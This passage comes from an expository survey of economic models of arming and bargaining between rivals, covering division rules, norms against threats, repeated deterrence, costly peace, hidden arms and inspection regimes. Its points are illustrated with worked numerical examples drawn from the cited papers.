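The size of the effect depends on how land and labour combine. Suppose the contested land is 100 units, neither side has any other land, each has 100 units of human capital, and output is the square root of land times labour. With m = 1, the results are:

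| What both sides expect | Guns each | Output each |
|---|---|---|
| War | 50 | 35 on average |
| Split-the-surplus | 45 | 52 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 35 | 57 |
| Equal sacrifice | 27 | 60 |
| No guns and an even split | 0 | 71 |

Threats matter less under equal sacrifice because they affect the settlement only through the ideal payoffs. In this example, two equally armed sides would each accept as little as a quarter of the land to avoid a war, so each side's ideal is three quarters. Another gun lets its owner hold out for a little more than a quarter, which reduces the rival's ideal to a little less than three quarters. But losing a little land matters little to a side with that much, so the rival's ideal payoff barely falls. The gun also uses up labour, which reduces its owner's ideal payoff and therefore the owner's claim.

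The ranking can fail when the sides differ. The rules then divide the land differently, and a side may prefer a rule that leads to more guns if that rule also gives it more land. Anbarci and colleagues couldn't solve this case analytically, so they explored it numerically. They found that equal sacrifice was still best for both sides unless the sides were very different or the contested land was unimportant, in which case no rule was best for both. They never found either of the other two rules to be best for both sides.

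None of these rules eliminates guns in that model. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2017), in *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, find that some rules can eliminate them if the rivals have enough to gain from trade. In their model, two identical countries divide a resource, each makes a different good from its share, and then they trade. War prevents trade. The gains from trade depend on σ, which measures how easily one good can replace the other. When σ is low, each country gains more from trade because the other's good is hard to replace.

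At σ = 2, a country is equally well off with half the resource and a trading partner as with the whole resource and no partner. At σ = 1.5, half with a partner is worth twice as much as the whole without one. When σ is 2 or less, a country free to choose its own share would leave its rival enough to trade with, which is more than the rival needs to prefer peace. The country's ideal payoff then doesn't depend on what either side could get by fighting, so under equal sacrifice guns don't affect the division and neither side builds any.

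Splitting the surplus can also support zero guns, but only when σ is between 1.5 and 2, and even then there is a second equilibrium in which both sides arm. When σ is below 1.5, the gains from trade are even larger, but arming returns because a side that arms against an unarmed rival can take a larger share and still benefit from plenty of trade. Under the Nash bargaining solution, both sides always arm, however large the gains from trade.

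So trade can remove the arming loss, but in Garfinkel and Syropoulos's analysis this requires both large gains from trade and a suitable division rule. They also warn that their results may not hold for rivals who must settle again in later periods.

### Threats that cost nothing to prepare

Long before these models, Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his earlier bargaining theory to cases where each side chooses what to threaten. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, restate his game in two stages. Both sides first choose threats, which together determine what each would get if they failed to agree. The Nash bargaining solution then gives the final payoffs.

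Nash's game resembles arming followed by bargaining, except that the choice of threats doesn't change what the two sides can achieve by agreeing. Suppose they are bargaining over 100 and would both get nothing if they failed to agree. They would settle on 50 each. Now suppose side 1 can threaten an action that would leave it with −10 and side 2 with −30 if they failed to agree. Agreeing would then make them better off by 140 in total. Each gains half of that, 70, so side 1 gets 60 and side 2 gets 40. The threat shifts 10 from side 2 to side 1, but they still have 100 to divide.

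If side 1 first had to spend 8 to make the threat possible, it would still do so, because it would gain 10. The two sides would then have only 92 between them. If side 2 could do the same, it would also spend 8, the threats would cancel out, and each side would end up with 42 instead of 50.

Anbarci and colleagues point out that in Nash's game the disagreement point can move but the set of possible agreements is fixed, whereas in their model guns change both. This is why one bargaining rule can be better than another for both sides in their model. If threats use up no resources, every rule that leads to an efficient agreement divides the same total, and one side can do better only if the other does worse.

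The weapon designs in Alexander's story would be close to Nash's kind of threat, since the AI offers them in place of an arsenal. But a threat moves the disagreement point only if the other side believes that the party making it would carry it out despite harming itself. Nash assumes this in his game. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) argue that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the parties interact repeatedly and can sign contracts.

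### Who would keep to a norm against threats

Anbarci and colleagues open their paper with Article 9 of the Japanese constitution, which renounces "the threat or use of force" in international disputes, and with several news reports of governments denouncing threats. They observe that the same governments keep arming. This may be hypocrisy, but they argue that a norm against threats could still save resources. If negotiators give less weight to what each side could do in a war, governments have less reason to buy guns.

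The models above support the second half of that argument, that both sides will buy fewer guns if a norm makes guns count for less in the division. But Anbarci and colleagues assume the division rule is fixed before anyone arms. A norm saves resources only if a side that could gain by breaking it has some reason not to.

Garfinkel, McBride and Skaperdas (2012), in *Governance and Norms as Determinants of Arming*, test this with a prize of fixed size and a weight b on guns:

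share₁ = bp₁ + ½(1 − b)

If b is 1, the sides divide in proportion to their chances of winning. If b equals φ, they split the surplus. If b is 0, each side gets half, however many guns it has. Garfinkel and colleagues call this a "cross-my-heart" society, after an idea of Thomas Schelling's. When m = 1, each side buys bS/4 guns, so a lower b reduces the loss from arming.

To break the norm, a side could secretly buy more guns and then fight instead of settling. If both sides are supposed to be unarmed, a tiny purchase is enough to win the war and take φS, compared with ½S from settling. So a norm of ignoring guns altogether can survive only if war destroys at least half the prize. In a less destructive world, both sides need some guns to deter such an attack, and they will buy them only if guns have some effect on the settlement. The smallest weight that works is

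b = 1 − 2√(φ(1 − φ))

For a prize of 100, this means:

| Fraction of the prize that war destroys | Smallest workable b | Guns each at that b | Guns each if they split the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 12.5 |
| 25% | 0.13 | 3.3 | 18.8 |
| 10% | 0.40 | 10 | 22.5 |
| 1% | 0.80 | 20 | 24.8 |

A norm can therefore reduce arming substantially even when war is only moderately destructive. The reduction compared with splitting the surplus is largest, at about 15 guns per side, when war would destroy a little over a quarter of the prize. A norm can reduce arming very little when war would destroy almost nothing.

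These numbers are probably too optimistic. In this model, a side that breaks the norm can only accept the prescribed division or fight. It can't use its guns to demand more. If war would destroy half of a prize of 100, and one side has a few guns while the other has none, the armed side could get about 50 by fighting and the unarmed side nothing. Splitting the surplus evenly would give them 75 and 25, which both would prefer to war. The armed side would settle for 50 only if it expected its rival to refuse anything less than half, even though refusing could leave the rival with nothing.

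Such an expectation can sustain itself, because if both sides are sure that nobody will accept less than half, neither gains by asking for more. But the same is true of many other divisions, and Garfinkel and colleagues don't explain why rivals would settle on an equal split. They suggest that a norm may come from a society's history or spread from its neighbours. War is also always an equilibrium in their model, because a side that expects its rival to fight can't keep the peace alone.

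Abreu and Pearce's 2007 results give a reason to doubt that rivals would ignore threats. In their model, two sides bargain over many periods, affect each other's payoffs while they wait, and can sign a binding contract at any time. There is a small chance that either side stubbornly follows a fixed plan. A rational side can then secure almost its full payoff from Nash's threat game by pretending to be stubborn. It demands exactly that payoff and carries out its Nash threat until the other side gives in. Both sides can do this, so the outcome approaches the division that threats would produce, and a more generous convention wouldn't last. Without binding contracts, however, many outcomes become possible again, and a norm could help select one.

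Stronger sides have a further reason to reject a norm. With guns held fixed, a side will accept an equal split only if φ times its chance of winning is no more than one half. If war destroys a quarter of the prize (φ = 0.75), a side that would win 80% of the time expects 60% of the prize from fighting and will reject an equal split.

Splitting the surplus takes strength into account, but it may still not satisfy a much stronger side. *Bargaining and Conflict with Up-Front Investments* (Schaller and Skaperdas, 2019) models rivals who first invest in weapons and then must spend more if they fight. Suppose the prize is 100, costs are equal, and one side's efforts are four times as effective as the other's. If α, which sets how weapons and later spending combine in the paper's formulas, is 0.5, the stronger side gets 80% of the prize by bargaining and nets 72. If both sides prepare for war instead,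 it wins 94% of the time and nets 83 on average. The weaker side nets 12 by bargaining and almost nothing by fighting.

The stronger side does better by fighting than by bargaining because its rival arms very little when it expects a war. When both expect to bargain, each invests 8 in weapons. When both expect to fight, the stronger side invests about 5 and the weaker side about 0.3. But the stronger side must commit to fighting before they invest, because both sides would gain by settling once the weapons exist. Schaller and Skaperdas also find that the stronger side almost always prefers conflict if the weaker side can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. So a division rule that takes little account of strength may save resources when the sides are equally strong, but may lead to war when they are not.

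Rivals are therefore most likely to keep to a norm against threats when they are roughly equal in strength and a war between them would be destructive. Skaperdas argues that norms matter even to states that care only about power, because military strength rules out some divisions but usually leaves many that both sides prefer to war. That seems right, but it doesn't show how much real norms have saved. Garfinkel and colleagues mention the widespread norm since 1945 against changing borders by force, and the open border between France and Germany, whose armies had repeatedly confronted each other in the decades before the First World War. But France and Germany also built common institutions that removed many issues from dispute, beginning with coal and steel, so we can't use their case to separate the effect of a norm from that of an enforceable agreement.

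## Extending the model over time: when low arms can last

Rivals who can't enforce an arms contract may still buy few guns if they expect to meet again, because a side that cheats can expect the other to arm next time. Suppose the two sides in the opening example, who divide a prize of 100 and buy 25 guns each, face a new prize of 100 every period. They agree to buy no guns, and to return permanently to 25 each if either side breaks the agreement.

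A side that cheats can take the whole prize with a tiny purchase of guns, which gains it 50 once, but it then nets 25 instead of 50 in every later period. If λ is the weight a side puts on the next period relative to this one, the later losses are worth 25λ/(1 − λ) today, which exceeds the gain when λ is above 2/3. Less patient sides can still limit their arms, for example to about 3 guns each when λ = 0.5.

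Garfinkel and Skaperdas trace this kind of argument to Robert Axelrod's 1984 work. The more the parties value the future, the more kinds of cooperation they can sustain. In Garfinkel's 1990 model, rivals can also sustain more cooperation when they are richer on average, and less when their resources fluctuate more.

But the argument assumes that the cheated side will survive to retaliate. A side that arms against an unarmed rival could conquer that rival instead of just taking a larger share of one prize.

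### How many guns deter an attack

Powell's *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (1993) allows for conquest. Two states take turns. Each, on its turn, sees its rival's guns, divides its resources between guns and consumption, and decides whether to attack. A war eliminates one of the states. If there is no attack, the turn passes to the rival. Guns don't accumulate in this model, so Fearon compares the decision to choosing how many soldiers to employ each year.

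Powell looks for a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each state responds only to the guns it sees now and not to its rival's past behaviour. Each state therefore keeps the peace by holding just enough guns that its rival, when its turn comes, would rather not attack, and not by threatening to punish old offences. If a state cut its guns any further, its rival would attack before the state could rebuild.

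How many guns is that? Here is a simple version of the calculation. Each state has resources R in every period and spends G of them on guns. One state considers a sudden build-up to X guns, followed by an attack. If it wins, it takes both states' resources, of which a fraction φ survives, and never has to arm again. If it loses, it gets nothing from then on. Peace holds if, for every X,

R − G ≥ (1 − λ)(R − X) + λ · p(X, G) · 2φR

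The left side is what a state keeps in each period of peace. The right side is the average value of attacking, with a weight of 1 − λ on this period and λ on all later periods together.

Suppose R is 100, m is 1 and φ is 0.6, so a winner gets 120 per period. With λ = 0.7, attacking an unarmed rival is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 120 = 114, compared with 100 for peace, so the states can't both stay unarmed. The lowest level of arms that deters an attack is 3.3 guns. Against a rival with that many, the best attack uses 27 guns and succeeds 89% of the time, but it is worth only 96.7, the same as a state with 3.3 guns keeps in peace.

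| λ | Fewest guns each that keep the peace | Most guns each that keep the peace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 38.9 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 34.8 |
| 0.8 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Above 0.8 | none | none |

Peaceful arms levels have an upper limit because a state that spends enough on guns has so little left to enjoy that it would rather risk war. Powell's model has the same feature. If it has a peaceful equilibrium with deterrence, it has a range of peaceful arms levels, and both states do best at the lowest.

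In the table, more patient states need more guns, the opposite of the result in the repeated contest. An attacker has to build up its arms only once but enjoys the winnings in every later period, so a state that cares more about the future finds conquest more attractive. According to Garfinkel and Skaperdas, Powell found that a longer future could add to the incentive to arm, and so did Skaperdas and Syropoulos in a different setting.

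The feedback mentioned in the first section also greatly increases the number of guns needed for deterrence. At λ = 0.8, 3.6 guns would be enough to deter a rival that kept all 100 of its resources in peacetime. But the rival needs 3.6 guns of its own, so it keeps only 96.4 and has less to lose by attacking. Deterring it now takes 5.6 guns. If both states have 5.6, deterrence takes 6.9, and so on until both have 13.3. Above λ = 0.8, the process never settles, and no level of guns keeps the peace.

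### When guns also buy leverage

In this version of the model, guns are useful only for attacking and deterring. In Fearon's 2018 model, they also give a state leverage on disputed issues, so it may want more guns than it needs for safety. This makes Fearon's model closer to an armed settlement.

Repetition can help states limit their competition over the issues, because a state that exceeds an agreed limit can expect its rival to do the same later. But what Fearon calls a "war constraint" limits how far they can cooperate. If they reduce their guns too far, one of them will do better by suddenly building up and attacking, and the other may not survive to retaliate.

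The inequality above can serve as a simple war constraint. Suppose the disputed issues are worth 40 per period, the states divide them in proportion to their guns, and each state's half provides 20 of its 100. Suppose also that a state still collects its usual half in the period when it attacks. Without restraint, the fixed-prize rule, G = mS/4, gives 10 guns each.

With λ = 0.7, the two states can agree to hold at 3.3 guns instead. A state that wanted a larger share of the issues without a war would buy about 8 guns and gain 3.6 once. If its rival responded by going back to 10 guns for good, the state that broke the agreement would lose 6.7 in every later period, so it does better to keep the agreement. The states save two thirds of what they would otherwise spend on guns, but they can't save the rest.

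With λ = 0.5, the rivals can go down to 1.1 guns without violating the war constraint, although the threat of returning to 10 is barely enough to keep them there. With λ = 0.8, they need 13.3 guns for safety, more than they would have bought for leverage, so restraint would save nothing.

The calculation also shows why good relations on the issues may not lead to disarmament. Even if the two states agreed to split the issues 50–50 permanently, regardless of how many guns each had, each would still need enough guns to make conquest unattractive.

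### When peace costs more than war

If guns are a recurring expense, states may fight to end it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show this in a two-period model. In each period, both sides buy guns and then choose between war and a settlement that splits the surplus. If they fight in the first period, war reduces the surplus to a fraction φ in both periods, but the winner takes all that remains and doesn't need guns in the second. If they settle, they must arm and bargain again.

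Suppose the two sides have 200 to divide in each period, and m and λ are both 1. If war would destroy 10%, each side will buy 45 guns in the second period and keep 55 of its 100 after settling. When the sides choose between war and settlement in the first period, they have already bought that period's guns. An even settlement therefore gives each side 100 now and 55 later, or 155 in total. War gives each side an even chance of winning 90% of the two periods' combined 400, which is worth 180.

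No other division would make both sides prefer to settle, because a settlement is worth 310 to them together and a war is worth 360. War destroys 40 units but saves the 90 they would have spent on guns in the second period.

With the general formula, equal rivals prefer war when

φ > (1 + λ) / (1 + λ + λm/2)

With λ = m = 1, the threshold is 0.8, so the rivals fight if war would destroy less than a fifth of the resources. The threshold rises to 0.86 if they put half as much weight on the second period, or to 0.89 if instead the contest is half as decisive (m = 0.5). A war that destroys nothing is always better than a settlement in this model.

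The two-period model covers a very short future and makes the strong assumption that one war eliminates the loser. Garfinkel and Skaperdas say the argument only requires the loser to be much weaker afterwards. McBride and Skaperdas show in *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries* (2005) that rivals can also fail to sustain settlements in a model with no final period.

Coe (2012), in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, calls the general idea "costly peace". If keeping the peace costs more than a war would, no deal can give both sides as much as they expect from fighting. The standard bargaining argument leaves out this possibility because it treats peace as free. Coe argues that the United States went to war with Iraq in 2003 because of what it cost to maintain the balance of power between them. His argument concerns the costs each side anticipated, which are hard to establish afterwards.

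Coe concludes that a war caused by costly peace may leave both sides better off on average than staying at peace would have. Outsiders who prevent such a war by making war more expensive might therefore do harm, unless they also make peace cheaper.

Costly peace still fits Fearon's 1995 argument that rational wars come from private information or an inability to commit. In the two-period example, a binding promise not to buy guns in the second period would make a settlement worth 200 to each side, more than any destructive war. Coe credits Powell's 2006 article *War as a Commitment Problem* with pointing out that the costs of arming might be enough to cause war. Unlike the states in a preventive war, the rivals in the two-period model fight even though they would remain equally strong, because neither can promise to stop arming. A merger would also end the arming, without the destruction,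 but these models don't include that option.

Commitment can also cause war. *Problems of Commitment in Arming and War* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2018) models rivals who meet only once and may choose between war and peace before they arm. War does extra damage to whatever the winner seizes from the loser. This matters more to the poorer side, because most of what it could win belongs to its rival, so it arms less for a war than for a settlement. The richer side may prefer to commit to war if the overall destruction isn't too severe, but both sides prefer to settle if they must arm before choosing. A poorer side that wants peace may be able to secure it by giving its rival some resources beforehand, even though this makes them more unequal.

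### Whether states arm in turn or at the same time

Peace in Powell's model depends on the order of moves. Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars*, keep most of his model but have the two countries choose their guns simultaneously. The countries then see each other's guns and decide whether to attack. If war is costly enough, they never fight. If the cost is low enough, they attack even when evenly matched, to avoid the cost of future arming. At costs in between, Jackson and Morelli find that lasting peace is impossible except in special cases, although war may take a long time to break out.

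The example with λ = 0.7 helps explain why. Suppose both countries are supposed to hold 3.3 guns. In Powell's game, if one country cut its guns, its rival could see the cut and build up before attacking. If the countries choose simultaneously, the rival has already bought its 3.3 guns by the time it sees the cut, and attacking with those isn't worthwhile unless the other country has fewer than about 0.8. So a country that expects its rival to hold 3.3 guns can save money by buying fewer. But if both do that, each can gain by buying a lot more and attacking.

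In equilibrium, each country chooses at random among at least three kinds of arsenal. "Doves" have few guns. "Hawks" have many and sometimes attack doves. "Deterrents" have enough to discourage a hawk but don't attack doves. War breaks out when a hawk meets a dove.

This result depends partly on the assumption that countries ignore the past. If a country expected its rival to remember a small cut and respond with a build-up in the next period, it would have a reason not to make the cut. But the rival would have to be willing to carry out the punishment, which may mean war.

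Jackson and Morelli also give the countries some chance of being able to make a binding peace agreement after they have armed. The agreement guarantees peace but doesn't limit how much each side arms beforehand. A higher chance of agreement makes peace more likely, but it can also reduce overall welfare, because the countries may arm more to improve their bargaining positions or to match a rival that does.

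### When guns pile up

A year's wages for soldiers buy one year of service, but warships and missiles last longer. In Fearon's 2011 model, each state can build one unit of arms per period and keeps everything it has built. It can attack after seeing what the other has built. In the simplest version, an attacker wins if it has at least a fixed multiple of the defender's arms and loses otherwise.

If the states are patient enough and want each other's territory enough, both build in every period until neither could win by building one more unit while the other built none. If an attacker needs three times as many arms as the defender to win, they stop at one unit each, since two against one isn't enough. If it needs twice as many, they stop at two units each, and if it needs one and a half times as many, they stop at three. The stopping point rises without limit as the multiple approaches one,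 and at one the race never ends.

The states in this version bear all their arming costs during the initial buildup, because their arms don't wear out or need maintenance. If the race would be long enough, they may prefer to fight right away. In Fearon's example, which uses a ratio-form contest, the states build three units each and stop. When he raises decisiveness from 1 to 2, they would have to build six each, and states that start with three units or fewer would rather fight at even odds. States that already have four or five units each finish the race peacefully.

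Fearon's model leaves little room for conventional arms control. Scholars have often represented arms races as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a treaty helps both states move to a better equilibrium with fewer arms, and a state that has been cheated can start arming again. In Fearon's model, a state that falls behind may not survive long enough to rearm. No arms level below the first stable one is an equilibrium, so the states have no better equilibrium to agree on.

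Arms control can still help states reduce arsenals that have become unnecessarily large. Suppose each state has four units, which are costly to maintain, and a change in technology makes three each stable. If four against three would tempt an attacker, neither state can safely cut first, but both would gain by cutting together. A treaty might also improve monitoring. Fearon interprets a period as the time a state can build before its rival notices and responds, so the size of the stable arsenal depends on how quickly each side can detect the other's buildup and respond.

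Arming is less predictable when the rivals are unequal. If one state wants territory and the other wants only security, the security-seeker will always build if it is sure that its rival is building. But then the rival has no reason to build, and if it doesn't, the security-seeker has no reason to either, so both choose at random whether to build. In Fearon's numerical examples, the race almost always ends in peace after the security-seeker arms and its rival doesn't, so a state with no aggressive aims may end up with more weapons than the state it fears.

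### Attack, defence and the middle ground

An advantage for the attacker generally makes low arms harder to maintain. In the example with λ = 0.7, if an attacker's gun is only half as effective as a defender's, the states need 1.3 guns each to keep the peace, instead of 3.3. If it is one and a half times as effective, they need 11.7 each. With any larger advantage, no level of guns keeps the peace.

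*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose their arms and decide whether to attack. The states do best when defense has a strong advantage, because a few arms are then enough to deter an attack. Their welfare falls as the advantage shifts towards the attacker but eventually rises again, so they do worst at an intermediate level of offensive advantage, not at the highest.

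The example shows only the first half of the U. As attacking gets easier, what each state keeps in peacetime falls from 98.7 to 96.7 and then to 88.3. Once peace fails, both states spend 70 on guns for a war that destroys 40% of their resources, and each averages only about 51. For welfare to rise again, the wars would presumably have to use fewer guns or destroy less.

In Jackson and Morelli's model, countries fight less often when guns have a stronger effect on the chance of winning, because they are more likely to choose arsenals that offset each other. But they may also spend more on guns, so the effect on welfare is ambiguous. In Fearon's 2011 model with equal rivals, by contrast, war becomes more likely when guns are more decisive, because the race to a stable level takes longer. The models differ in whether guns last and whether states move predictably, so we can't predict from the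 offence–defence balance alone whether states will fight or how much they will arm.

### Trade and armed peace

Trade makes peace more valuable if war would end that trade, as it does in Garfinkel and Syropoulos's 2025 comparison of war and peace. We can add a simple version of trade to the two-period model by supposing that it makes the contested resources worth 25% more in each period of peace, so that the two sides divide 250 instead of 200. War would still destroy 10% of the original resources, and the winner would have nobody to trade with. An even settlement now gives each side 125 in the first period. In the second period, each side gets 125 again but spends 45 on guns. Each side's total is 205, compared with 180 from war, so the sides that would have fought without trade now settle.

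Each side still buys 45 guns in the second period, the same number as without trade. Trade increases the surplus that peace saves, but under the surplus rule guns don't affect how the sides divide that surplus. So trade can prevent a war without reducing the number of guns under the settlement that replaces it.

The results change under other assumptions. Some division rules can eliminate guns when the gains from trade are large, as the previous section described, but that result came from a model in which the rivals settle only once. When two large countries trade with each other, their arming also changes their trade prices, and trade typically leads them to arm less. Skaperdas and Syropoulos found in *Guns, Butter, and Openness* that trade can instead lead two small countries to arm more when they contest a resource and trade with the rest of the world. At some world prices, the resource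 becomes so valuable that the extra arming costs them more than they gain from trade.

The difference seems to be whether the rivals need each other. A country that can sell captured oil to anyone loses little by ruining its neighbour. In *Trade Openness and the Settlement of Domestic Disputes*, Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2015) study a similar problem within one country, where groups that contest a resource can trade with the outside world. The groups' settlements cover only the current period, and can fail if the groups care enough about the future.

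### Where an arms contract would still help

Repetition is most effective at reducing the guns that rivals buy for leverage. In the example with λ = 0.7, it reduced each state's guns from 10 to 3.3 without any outside enforcement. The remaining 3.3 guns are what each state needs to protect itself against a sudden attack, and a threat to retaliate later can't replace them.

A binding contract for no guns would save those too. It would be worth 1.1 per period to each state at λ = 0.5, 3.3 at λ = 0.7 and 13.3 at λ = 0.8. At λ = 0.85, where no level of guns keeps the peace, both states would put everything they have into a war and average 51, so the contract would be worth 49. In this example, patient rivals have the most to gain from an arms contract, even though patience was supposed to let them do without one.

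However, the contract would have to prevent the build-up or stop it before the attack. If it only recorded a promise, a state that broke it and attacked an unarmed rival would average 117 instead of 100 at λ = 0.85, and no rival would be left to seek enforcement.

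## Deciding what each side can see: open and hidden arms

In the opening example, each side knew the prize, the other side's resources and how many guns the other would buy, and each still bought 25 guns. Letting side 2 see side 1's purchase before choosing its own wouldn't have reduced arming. If side 1 bought only 10 guns, side 2 would buy about 22, and side 1 would net about 22 instead of the 25 it nets when both buy 25 guns. Side 1's best choice is still 25 guns, and so is side 2's best reply.

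Whether openness reduces arming depends on what becomes visible:

- **Guns.** A side may see what its rival has built, or what it is still building.
- **Goals.** A side may know what its rival wants and how much it would give up to get it.
- **The decision procedure.** A side may be able to read the rule that will choose its rival's future guns, such as a general staff's plan or a program's code.

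A satellite photograph of a missile silo shows guns but not goals, and a rival with well-known goals may still have a hidden arsenal.

### Why a side with no secrets creates one

In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) study two states that start with no private information, invest in military capacity and then bargain. They find that the states have reason to keep each other uncertain about their exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war. This would explain why real states spend so much on secrecy and often disagree about who is stronger.

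*Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the reasoning with a simple model. A leader and a challenger divide a prize of 100. The challenger first decides in secret whether to spend 5 on guns. The leader then makes one offer, and the challenger either accepts it or goes to war. Suppose that a war with an armed challenger leaves 60 of the 100 and the challenger wins half the time, so it expects 30 from fighting. If the challenger is unarmed, the war leaves 80 and it wins a quarter of the time, so it expects 20.

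If the leader were sure that the challenger had armed, it would offer 30, but the challenger could then skip the guns, save 5 and still collect 30. If the leader were sure that the challenger hadn't armed, it would offer 20, and the challenger would do better to arm and fight, for an average of 25 after paying for the guns. So neither the challenger's decision to arm nor the leader's offer can be predictable.

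In equilibrium, the challenger arms 20% of the time. If the leader offers 30, it keeps 70 for certain. If it offers 20, it keeps 80 when the challenger is unarmed, but an armed challenger fights, which leaves the leader with 30 on average. Both offers are therefore worth 70 to the leader, so it is willing to vary them and makes each half the time. The challenger nets 25 on average whether it arms or not, so it is also willing to vary its choice. War breaks out when an armed challenger gets the low offer, which happens 10% of the time.

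The link between guessing and war holds well beyond this example. *Investing in Failure*, by Meirowitz and Ramsay, describes the 2008 result as showing that hidden investments lead to a risk of war exactly when the sides choose them at random. A better negotiating procedure may not remove the risk. The paper cites work by Fey and Ramsay showing that no procedure can guarantee peace when each side's private information affects what both would get from a war, as information about guns does.

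### What inspection does to the amount spent

Now suppose the leader always sees whether the challenger has armed before making its offer. An armed challenger gets 30 and an unarmed one gets 20, so the challenger always spends 5 on guns. War no longer occurs, but average spending on guns rises from 1 to 5. The two sides together lose 5 either way, because when guns are hidden they lose 1 to arming and 4 to destruction.

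Inspections that sometimes fail can do better than either extreme:

| Chance that the leader sees the guns | Chance of arming | Chance of war | Average loss from arming | Average loss from war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 10% | 1 | 4 |
| 25% | 20% | 5% | 1 | 2 |
| Just under 50% | 20% | Almost 0% | 1 | Almost 0 |
| Above 50% | 100% | 0% | 5 | 0 |

Inspections sometimes reveal that an unarmed challenger is weak. To keep the challenger willing to stay unarmed, the leader has to be more generous when an inspection reveals nothing, and generous offers prevent wars. If inspections have more than a 50% chance of succeeding, even a generous offer every time wouldn't be enough, so the challenger always arms. Meirowitz and colleagues state that inspections don't change the chance of arming unless they are certain to succeed, but in the example, their own condition for the challenger to be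 indifferent between arming and staying unarmed can't hold above 50%.

*Strategic Investments in Bargaining Positions*, which also models investment before bargaining, similarly finds that the combined loss from failed bargaining and sunk investments is lower when information is noisy than when it is complete. So rivals may waste less when they can see each other only partially than when they can see everything.

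The challenger nets 25 in every row of the table, so it has no reason to welcome inspectors. The leader gets all the savings.

Outsiders who try to help can also increase arming. If they promised aid that left 10 more of the prize intact after any war, the challenger would arm 29% of the time instead of 20%, and the chance of war would rise from 10% to 12%. If they gave military help that raised only an armed challenger's chance of winning, from 50% to 60%, arming would again rise to 29%, but the chance of war would fall to 9%. An embargo that raised the price of guns from 5 to 8 wouldn't reduce arming. The leader would make the low offer more often, and the chance of war would rise to 16%. Only a price above 10 would stop the challenger from arming.

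These results depend on the challenger's guns being ready before the leader can do anything about them.

### When seeing a build-up can prevent it

Many weapons take time to build, and a rival that sees a program early can attack before it is finished. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, analyze this case. Suppose one state could spend 5 on a weapon that would later force its rival to concede an extra 30. The rival would lose only 10 by fighting a preventive war. If the rival is sure to see the program, it will attack, and the state will have wasted its 5. So the state doesn't arm, and there is no war.

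If the rival might miss the program, their formulas give the following results:

| Chance of detecting the program | Chance of arming | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 80% | 71% | 64% |
| 90% | 0% | 0% |

War is so common here because its losses are small compared with the shift in power, and because the rival sometimes attacks a state that hasn't armed. Better detection makes war less likely, but at first it makes arming more likely. The rival has more trust in a report that finds no arms program when detection is good, so it is less likely to attack after one, which makes a secret program more attractive. Once the chance of detection passes 83%, the program is no longer worth its cost.

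This is the most encouraging result so far on spending, but it applies only to sharp shifts in power. If the weapon would shift only 8, the rival would rather concede 8 than fight a war that costs it 10, so the state would openly spend 5 to gain 8. The guns in the opening example also cause small shifts, since near equilibrium each one moves the division by about one percentage point. A side could keep adding them openly without ever giving its rival a good reason to attack.

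The model also leaves out the rival's spending on the arms it needs to attack. In practice, the rival would need guns to make its threat believable, for the same reason that the war constraint kept both states armed in the repeated model. Openness might therefore prevent a weapons program without removing the arsenal that deters it.

### Why rivals refuse inspections

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states keep weapons programs hidden, despite the trouble this causes, partly because inspections can reveal too much. Fear of cheating alone can't explain the secrecy, since a state could prove its compliance by opening its territory. But inspectors who look for forbidden weapons also learn other things, such as where a base is vulnerable. A deal therefore has to be transparent enough to deter cheating and secure enough that the inspecting side won't use what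 it learns to attack or to win an arms race.

In a simplified example, a state would gain 30 by cheating undetected and lose 10 if caught, so on average it gains nothing by cheating if inspectors would catch it at least 75% of the time. The inspecting state would lose 15 by attacking instead of keeping the deal, before counting anything its inspectors had learned. If inspections good enough to catch 75% of cheating also gave it information worth 11 in an attack, the deal could hold. If the information was worth 19, the inspecting state would rather attack, so the other state won't let the inspectors in.

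Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed nothing else of military value, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. In the simplified version, a 97% chance of detection would be enough even if the gain from undetected cheating were 300. In their main model, one state can arm and the other monitors it, but they get similar results in an appendix where both can arm.

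The problem is worst when the forbidden weapons are small, quick to make or easy to mistake for something civilian, and when they are kept near other secrets. Inspectors can check a ban on producing fissile material at a few large plants, but they might have to search many military bases to check a ban on turning that material into bombs. Inspections are also riskier for a secretive state whose army runs the sites than for one with a free press and civilian owners.

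Coe and Vaynman trace the problem through three sets of negotiations:

- Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. In their account, it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The United States therefore never got the reassurance it wanted, which contributed to the 2003 war.
- Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France wouldn't accept limits without them. The most successful agreements covered large warships, which spies could count.
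- During the Cold War, most agreements between the superpowers limited weapons that each side could monitor on its own. They agreed to inspections only in the rare cases where both thought the risk was small.

These cases give good reason to think the trade-off matters, though it's harder to say how much arming it has caused. The arms races account for almost 40% of world military spending over two centuries, but safer inspections might have prevented only part of that spending. New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) adds that political uncertainty caused by leadership changes or unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries.

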